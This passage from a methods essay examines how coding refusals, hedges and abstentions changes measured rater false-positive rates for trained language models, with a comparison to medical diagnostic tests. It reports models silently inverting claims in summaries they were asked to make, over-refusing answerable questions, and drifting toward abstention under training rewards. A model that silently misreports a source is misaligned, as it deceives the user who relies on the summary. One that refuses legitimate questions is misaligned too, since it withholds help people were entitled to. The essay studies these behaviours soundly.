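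On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the large Tulu 3 model summarized claims it disagreed with faithfully in 90.9 percent of cases after imitation training, but in only 36.3 percent after preference training. Silent inversions rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, and hedged summaries from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. Models from other developers failed differently. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 46.6 percent of cases and silently inverted the claim in 1.3 percent. A single rate of unfaithful summaries would count refusals and inversions equally, although readers need the original document to notice an inversion but not a refusal.

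A silent inversion in a summary misreports the document but, unlike a wrong answer to a question, may well state the truth, because these documents contained claims the model judged false. The result therefore shows that preference training can replace faithful replies with undisclosed changes, but not that it makes models produce more false statements about the world.

Other comparisons also found that this stage makes models more confident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared the imitation and preference stages of four open models, including Tulu 3. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the probability a model gave its chosen option and its accuracy widened in all four, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy barely changed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model in several ways on the same data and found that imitation kept its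 confidence in line with its accuracy, but DPO and reinforcement learning did not. The study's design may have contributed to this, because for two of the question sets, the "worse" answer in every training pair was an empty reply, which directly taught the model to prefer any answer to none.

However, a model can become more confident and still refuse more often. Preference training made both OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 more overconfident. When Moon told the models to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure, OLMo 3 abstained on 48 percent of questions after imitation training and 70 percent after preference training, while Tulu 3 stayed at 5 or 6 percent throughout.

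### Training that rewards abstention

Rewarding abstention makes models abstain more, sometimes too much. Many training methods generate several replies to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one false answer. If every reply that isn't correct scores −1, both score the same and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If an abstention scores 0 instead, it beats the false answer and becomes more likely.

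*KARL* (2026) tracked abstentions and accuracy under both kinds of reward while training a small Llama model on factual questions. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions fell to zero early on, and accuracy then rose steadily. With fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1, abstentions climbed rapidly and accuracy fell. Early in training, the model had few correct answers to learn from, and abstaining was the easiest way to score higher than a false answer. Once every reply in a group was an abstention, all the replies scored the same and learning stopped.

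A better-balanced reward can make a model abstain more often without losing many correct answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a Qwen model that had rarely abstained did so after training on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent because it chose better when to answer, not because it had gained knowledge. It answered about 18 percent of all the questions correctly, slightly less than before.

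A model can also refuse often but choose badly which questions to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered passages so that some questions no longer had a reliable answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 percent of these, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered. If a study of raters counted refusals as incorrect, such a model would have poor accuracy and a misleadingly low false positive rate.

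The share of refusals can change even when nobody is training for it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals before and after developers fine-tuned several models to sound warmer. In 14,000 replies to medical questions, a large Llama model's refusals fell from 633 to 50 when it became warmer and rose to 710 when it became colder. A Mistral model's refusals on trivia questions rose from 14 to 147 when it became warmer. The researchers left refusals out of their results, except in a test about disinformation, where they counted a refusal as correct. The shifts are at most a few percent of replies, which is too small to explain large differences in error rates, but their direction is inconsistent, so a reader can't adjust for them.

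### How one line in a prompt raised abstention to 91 percent

Instructions can change the mix of refusals and guesses much more than training can. Kalai and colleagues proposed that a question state how sure a model must be before answering. Moon tested whether models follow such a rule or merely react to its wording.

The main experiment used three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, for a total of 12 checkpoints with three to eight billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions. The prompt included a threshold of 50, 75 or 90 percent, an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right was below that threshold, and the credit for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

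| Average abstention rate | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75 percent, adding the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. A model that declines a question at one threshold and answers it at a stricter one can't be following the rule, unless the stated threshold changes its estimate of being right. Without the line, models did this on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and the worst checkpoint did it on 40 percent.

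Abstention was already at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that had started between 38 and 63 percent. Other changes of wording also had large effects. At the 75 percent threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 percent. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55 percent.

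Moon also tested whether the models went wrong because they couldn't judge their own chance of being right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test (0.46 and 0.31), but still barely changed how often they abstained when answering for themselves.

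When the models were asked separately whether an answer was true, the probabilities they gave contained some usable information about their accuracy, and a program could recalibrate them using questions with known answers. When the program applied the 50 percent threshold itself, it let through answers to 46 percent of the questions, and 71 percent of those answers were right. With the extra line, the models had answered only 7 percent of the questions at that threshold. However, the recalibration questions have to be suitable. At a 75 percent threshold, a program calibrated on the easier trivia set let through so many wrong answers on PopQA that it scored worse than abstaining on everything.

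Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to apply thresholds of 50 and 90 percent and then tried others. The model answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at the more lenient 30 percent threshold. At 75 percent it answered 1 percent of questions, but more than 92 percent when it was also told to reply in a few words. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for a short reply still removed its tendency to decline.

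These are small open models, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. The effect of the extra line is still a serious concern for studies of raters. If refusals count as incorrect, a rise in abstention to 91 percent would lower the false positive rate almost to the rate at which raters approve refusals, whatever they thought of the remaining answers. Rewriting a prompt between two versions of a model could have a larger effect than any training stage described here.

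### When the coding of abstentions makes the difference

The numbers also depend on how researchers identify abstentions. Moon used two methods. In one, a grading model checked the whole reply for an attempted answer. In the other, a program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". The two methods gave the following results for the final version of OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions at the 75 percent threshold.

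| | Program finds an answer | Program finds an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Grader finds an answer | 234 | 64 |
| Grader finds an abstention | 143 | 559 |

The grader and the program counted similar numbers of abstentions, 702 and 623, but the scores were −0.234 and −0.543 per question. The coding of abstentions accounted for 0.273 of this 0.309 gap, and small differences in the answers that each score used accounted for the rest.

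The 143 replies that only the grader counted as abstentions explain the size of the gap. The grader gave them zero points. The program scored them as answers, using the answers the model had given when told never to abstain, and only 18 percent of those were right. A wrong answer loses three points at this threshold, so the program's score for each of these replies was below minus two on average.

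The grader was probably more accurate. It agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1 percent of 240 randomly chosen replies, while the program agreed on 83.8 percent. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, hardly any abstentions appeared in the first sentence, so the program missed nearly all of them. But some of the replies that the grader counted as abstentions didn't express doubt. For OLMo 3, about a quarter of the abstentions that the program missed were replies that had hit the length limit.

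The same problem occurs with larger and newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* searched replies for phrases that typically open a refusal and found refusal rates of 32.8 percent for GPT-5 mini and 7.0 percent for Opus 5. When two judge models read the replies, the rates were 20.9 and 11.5 percent. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 refuses in a conversational tone that the search misses. GPT-5 mini therefore seems to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5 by the phrase search, but less than twice as often by the judge models. If preference training changes how a model words its refusals, a phrase search could show a change in the refusal rate when there was none.

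### What an "artificial" rise means

The 19.2-point rise comes entirely from a change in the mix of answers, so it is not evidence that the model argues more persuasively or that raters have become less careful.

The harm is still real. Before training, raters approve 10 confident errors in 200 questions, or 5 percent. Afterwards they approve 35, or 17.5 percent. Anyone who relies on their approval will accept 3.5 times as many confident errors, and the harm to that person is the same whether errors have become harder to spot or more common.

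The disagreement is therefore about which claim a figure supports.

| Claim | Figure that bears on it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives more correct answers | Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Raters are easier to fool with a confident error | Approval of confident errors | 50% | 50% |
| A failure of any kind is more likely to get past raters | False positive rate, all failures counted | 28.3% | 47.5% |
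| Raters let through more confident errors | Approved confident errors, of all questions | 5% | 17.5% |
| An approved reply is less likely to be fully correct | Correct replies, of all approved | 67.9% | 55.8% |

Accuracy shows only how many correct answers the model gave. Guessing can raise that number without any gain in knowledge, as in the two-option example. Raters' approval of confident errors can shift just because the trained model attempts harder questions.

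The distinction also affects what a developer should do. Here, approved confident errors rose because the model stopped declining 50 questions. Teaching it to decline them again would bring those errors back down to 10, even if raters were no more careful. If the model stayed the same, raters would have to cut their approval of confident errors from 50 percent to about 14 percent to get the same result. If raters had instead become easier to fool, giving them more time or better tools would address the cause.

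## Testing whether a result depends on the coding rule

Researchers should decide which claim about raters they are testing before they start counting, because the claim determines the denominator. They then have to decide which replies count as wrong.

### Writing the rule first

Researchers should write the coding rule before they see which replies the raters approved. It should define each class, give examples of borderline replies and set the order in which labellers check for the classes, because one reply can fit several. For example, a labeller who checks for refusals first would code "I have no reliable information, but I think it was 1885" as a refusal, while one who looks for a date first would code it as a hedged answer.

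In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), which tests models that judge a speaker's age from a recording, a program checked each reply first for error messages, then for an opening "yes" or "no", and only then for refusal phrases. Refusal phrases came last because models sometimes answered and then used a word that also appears in refusals. This order affected 38 of 23,544 replies, and recoding them changed five published rates by at most 0.2 points. The researchers left errors, refusals and unclear replies out of their rates, but reported the number of usable replies beside each rate. Yes-or-no questions leave little room for ambiguity, so the order of checks probably matters more for an ordinary assistant's replies.

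It also helps to pilot the coding rule on a small sample of replies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how models refuse harmful requests. They coded 20 to 25 replies in each of three pilot rounds, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions after each round. They decided to code each reply by what it does, because some models announce a refusal and then comply.

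Readers can't easily check that a coding rule was set before the results were known. In Moon's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training with faulty automatic checkers, the code could not total the answers confirmed as wrong until Moon had signed the specification. Moon also published a digital fingerprint of the research plan and had an outside service timestamp a record made before grading, but acknowledges that the rest of the timeline depends on the project's own records. According to the log, Moon changed the program's test for abstentions after fixing the plan but before grading any output, which is much less worrying than changing it after the scores are known.

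### Labelling without knowing the model or the verdict

Labellers who know which version of the model wrote a reply can shift the result without meaning to. In the invented data set, the false positive rate rises by 4.2 points from the untrained model to the trained one when hedged and partly correct answers count as incorrect and refusals are left out. A labeller who expects the untrained model to be cautious might treat all its hedged answers as refusals but count the trained model's hedged answers as incorrect. The rate would then fall by 4.1 points, from 55.0 to 50.9 percent. If the labeller did the reverse, it would rise by 6.3 points, from 46.7 to 53.0 percent.

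Labellers shouldn't see the raters' verdicts either, since knowing that a rater approved a doubtful reply could make it look more like an answer. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a researcher labelled 100 replies in shuffled order, without seeing the names of the models or the verdicts of two judge models. The options were "complied", "partial", "refused" and "unsure". The sample was deliberately weighted towards replies that the judges were likely to get wrong, such as long refusals.

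The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these replies, and the researcher agreed with them on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the researcher labelled it compliance, so a refusal rate based on the judges' labels is probably a little too high. Only one person labelled the replies, so the study can't show whether a second person would have labelled them the same way.

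### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two people should therefore label the replies independently, and the researchers should report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading if most replies belong to one class. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows this with passes and fails, and the same numbers work for refusals and hedged answers. Suppose each labeller calls 90 of 100 replies refusals and 10 hedged answers, and their labels match on 90 replies. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "refusal" for 81 percent of replies (0.9 × 0.9) and "hedged" for 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), for an expected agreement of 82 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

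κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, the labellers agree on 85 refusals. Each also labels 10 replies as hedged, but only 5 replies get that label from both. If both had put every reply in the same class, expected agreement would be 100 percent and kappa would be undefined. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common standard for strong agreement, but notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

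Several recent studies measured agreement on the kinds of label that a study of raters would need. *PsychoSafe* (2026), *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) had people decide whether replies were refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) added a class for replies that comply but include a disclaimer, an ethical warning or some element of refusal. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors gave students' homework partial marks, and in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), researchers graded written explanations of what a program does.

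| Study | Labels | Agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|
| *PsychoSafe* | Refusal or not | Kappa 0.85 |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Refusal or not | 82–90%, kappa 0.70 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Refusal or not | 90–95% |
| Moon | Correct, wrong or abstention | 97%, kappa 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | Full, partial or no compliance | Kappa 1.00 |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Compliance, compliance with a disclaimer, or refusal | 96%, kappa 0.84 |
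| *Beyond Unit Tests* | Part marks | Kappa 0.77 |
| *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* | Grades from 1 to 5 | Kappa 0.57 |

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* had three labellers and used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Moon's second labeller was an instance of Claude, so the agreement figure there doesn't measure agreement between people.

People mostly agree on refusals, but overall agreement can be high even when they often disagree about replies that fall between a refusal and a full answer. Khorramrouz and Levy's labellers agreed on 97 percent of refusals but only 49 percent of the replies with a disclaimer. The overall kappa was still 0.84 because 86 percent of the replies were refusals. The labellers for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and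 then offered some help. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each class separately.

Li and colleagues may have reported a perfect score for a similar set of classes because their two labellers were co-authors who had worked through the pilot rounds. Khorramrouz and Levy used outside graduate students. Li and colleagues also looked for hedges within refusals, but neither the labellers nor the judge model found any, so kappa was undefined. Both studies used harmful requests, so neither shows whether people would agree on how to label a hedged factual answer such as "I think it was 1885."

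Agreement with an automatic judge can't replace agreement between people. For *FalseReject* (2025), nine people labeled each of 500 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority label matched the judge's in 92.5 percent of cases, but the match rate could be that high whether they usually agreed with each other or often split five to four.

Graded labels produce more disagreement, though often by only one step. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the grader's kappa was 0.98 on multiple-choice questions and 0.65 to 0.74 on the other types, even though the measure gave credit for near misses. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that a judge model gave exactly the reference grade for 38 to 58 percent of replies, depending on the quality it was grading, but came within one step for 85 to 93 percent. A cut-off can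 turn a one-step difference into opposite verdicts. In the study of program explanations, for example, a grade of 4 counted as correct and a grade of 3 did not.

Disagreement over labels can change the result even if the labellers have no bias. If they classed a random half of the hedged answers in the invented data set as refusals, both before and after training, the 4.2-point rise would shrink to about 1.9 points.

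### Eight rules for one table

Once the labels are final, the researchers should publish, for each version of the model, how many replies of each kind the raters approved, rejected or were unsure about. Readers can then apply whichever coding rule they prefer. They would also need the labels for individual questions to repeat the analysis of Wen and colleagues, who compared only questions that both versions got wrong.

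Confident errors always count as incorrect in the false positive rate. Researchers can choose whether to count each of three other types of reply (hedged, partly correct and refused) as incorrect, which gives eight possible rules. The denominator excludes replies that don't count as incorrect, whether researchers code them as correct or drop them from the analysis.

| Replies counted as incorrect besides confident errors | Before | After | Change in points |
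|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/20 (50.0%) | 35/70 (50.0%) | 0 |
| Hedged | 16/40 (40.0%) | 38/80 (47.5%) | +7.5 |
| Partly correct | 22/40 (55.0%) | 53/100 (53.0%) | −2.0 |
| Refused | 16/80 (20.0%) | 36/80 (45.0%) | +25.0 |
| Hedged and partly correct | 28/60 (46.7%) | 56/110 (50.9%) | +4.2 |
| Hedged and refused | 22/100 (22.0%) | 39/90 (43.3%) | +21.3 |
| Partly correct and refused | 28/100 (28.0%) | 54/110 (49.1%) | +21.1 |
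| All three | 34/120 (28.3%) | 57/120 (47.5%) | +19.2 |

How refusals are counted matters most. The rate rises by 19 to 25 points under the four rules that count them as incorrect, but changes by between −2.0 and +7.5 points under the other four. A researcher who found this pattern in real data should report that the size of the effect depends on how refusals are counted, and that its direction is uncertain when they aren't counted as incorrect.

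The first rule counts only confident errors, so a change in the mix of answers can't affect the approval rate it produces. If raters had approved 60 percent of confident errors after training instead of 50, the rate under this rule would show the full 10-point increase.

Chance is a separate source of uncertainty. With so few replies, the changes of −2.0 and +7.5 points each have a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 or 19 points, so neither would be good evidence of a real change. The 25-point rise exceeds its margin of about 14 points. If all eight rules agreed on the direction of a change, that direction wouldn't depend on the coding, but the change could still be due to chance, because the rules are all applied to the same replies.

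### How far the rate could move without a rule

The eight rules treat all replies of one kind alike. Without a written rule, a labeller could decide case by case which hedged, partly correct and refused replies to count as incorrect. Let E be the number of confident errors, A the number of those that raters approved, x the number of unclear replies that they approved, and y the number that they did not. The false positive rate must then lie between

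lowest rate = A / (E + y)

highest rate = (A + x) / (E + x).

Counting an unclear reply as incorrect adds one to the denominator. If raters approved the reply, it also adds one to the numerator, which raises any rate below 100 percent. If they did not, the numerator stays the same, so the rate can only fall. The lowest rate therefore comes from counting only the unapproved unclear replies as incorrect, and the highest from counting only the approved ones.

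| | E | A | x | y | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 24 | 76 | 10/96 (10.4%) | 34/44 (77.3%) |
| After | 70 | 35 | 22 | 28 | 35/98 (35.7%) | 57/92 (62.0%) |

The range is narrower after training because there are 50 unclear replies instead of 100. The two ranges overlap so much that, without a coding rule, the rate could have fallen by as much as 41.6 points or risen by as much as 51.5.

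The rate could reach these extremes only if labellers sorted the unclear replies by the raters' verdicts, which is why labellers shouldn't see those verdicts. If labellers instead split each kind of reply in a way unrelated to approval, then apart from chance the rate would stay between the lowest and highest values in the eight-rule table, which are 20 and 55 percent before training and 43.3 and 53 percent after it.

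Hiding the raters' verdicts from labellers doesn't guarantee that the labels are independent of the verdicts. A strongly worded caveat may lead a labeller to call a reply a refusal and a rater to reject it, even though neither knows what the other decided. The rate could then fall outside the narrower range, but not outside the worst-case bounds.

### Unclear results in medical tests

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a scan or blood test gives no clear result. They compare the test with a more reliable examination, called the reference standard, which serves as the ground truth. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, so the false positive rate is 100 percent minus the specificity.

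Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend a three-by-two table, with rows for positive, inconclusive and negative results and columns for people with and without the disease. The inconclusive row includes only valid results, where the test worked but its result was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. They also recommend reporting failed or missing tests separately, with their causes.

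Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the choice of rule with a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 15 percent of results were inconclusive. If those results are left out, specificity rounds to 100 percent, and 99 percent of the people who test positive have cancer. Shinkins and colleagues argue that if the scan is to replace an existing examination, inconclusive results should count as positive, because those patients would still need further investigation. Specificity then falls to 83 percent, and only 58 percent of the people who test positive have cancer. Sensitivity barely changes, rising from 94 to 95 percent.

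A stricter approach, called "intention to diagnose", counts every unclear result as a mistake. An unreadable scan is a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. Schütz's medical dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), applied this approach to 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, with 2,298 patients. Sensitivity fell from 98.2 to 92.7 percent, and the positive likelihood ratio, which compares how often people with and without the disease test positive, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

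Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies and disputed the approach in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as mistakes (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

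The false positive rate therefore ranges from 11.0 to 24.1 percent, depending on how unreadable scans are counted. Ma and colleagues showed that leaving out unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity, provided that among people with the same disease status, unreadable scans are no more likely than others to have given a wrong result. In their simulations, which met this condition, the intention-to-diagnose approach made both measures too low. With a tenth of the results missing, each measure was about 12 percent below its true value.

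The condition may not hold for heart scans. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, unclear results are especially common where arteries are calcified, and a doctor who had to interpret those images might make more mistakes than usual. If so, excluding the unclear results overstates the test's accuracy, but counting them all as mistakes may still understate it.

Intention to diagnose is therefore more useful as a worst case than as an estimate. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) review the available methods. They accept it as a way to find the lower limit of sensitivity and specificity, but warn that it often gives biased estimates. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* shows how a worst case can strengthen a finding. Older scanners produced most of the unclear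 results. The conservative rule lowered the CT scans' scores, but CT still outperformed two other heart tests.

### What carries over to studies of raters

In a study of raters, the rater takes the place of the medical test, so a rater's "unsure" corresponds to an inconclusive test result. Under intention to diagnose, "unsure" about a wrong answer would count as a false positive. In the earlier variant of the invented data set, raters were unsure about half of the hedged errors. With refusals left out, the false positive rate would fall under this rule from 38/60 (63.3 percent) to 61/110 (55.5 percent), whereas it rose when "unsure" counted as disapproval.

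The distinction between valid results and failed tests also applies here. The reply "I don't have reliable information about that" is a valid result, while a reply cut off by the length limit is a technical failure. Researchers should count the two separately and give the cause of each failure.

Medical researchers' methods for filling in missing results don't suit refusals or partly correct answers. A second scan might show what an unreadable one missed, but a refusal has no hidden answer to recover. Researchers can ask the model to guess, but that produces a new reply that the raters never judged. If a model says of the Brooklyn Bridge, "John Roebling designed it, and it opened in 1889", researchers already know that the date is wrong. They only have to decide how to classify the whole reply, which no statistical model can estimate.

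In medical research, too, guidelines don't guarantee good reporting. Under the STARD guideline, researchers should explain how they handled unclear results. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well studies followed the guideline and found that only 400 of 1,156 studies (35 percent) reported such results adequately.

### Guarding against a convenient choice

Researchers who calculate a result under eight rules may be tempted to pick the figure they like. With the invented data set, a team could report a rise of 25 points if it wanted an alarming result, or a fall of 2 if it wanted a reassuring one. Even if it published all eight figures, most readers would remember the one in the summary.

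The remedy is to name one main rule in advance, explain why it fits the question, and report results under the other rules as checks. A team asking whether wrong answers have become more convincing might count confident and hedged errors, report partly correct answers separately, and leave out refusals. A team asking how often failures of any kind get past raters would count refusals and partly correct answers too. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before seeing which answers the raters approved.

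As long as the researchers don't use a favourable check to make up for a main result that failed, the checks don't give them extra chances to find an effect and can only show that the main result is less secure than it looked. The team should also say in advance what would count as a failed check, such as an effect in the opposite direction or less than half the size of the main result, to avoid arguing about it afterwards.

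Moon's study comes close to testing whether its results depend on the coding rule. The coding of abstentions had a large effect on its scores, so the choice of grader mattered. Moon used a grading model for the main analysis, fixed in advance how large an effect would count as a clear yes or a clear no, and then repeated the tests with a simple program as the grader. The decision changed in two of the seven main tests. Moon names these two beside the main results, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the grader.

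The main rule may still turn out to be bad. For example, the trained model may start to answer questions with questions, which no class covers. The researchers can then add a class, but they should say when they added it and also report the result under the original rule.
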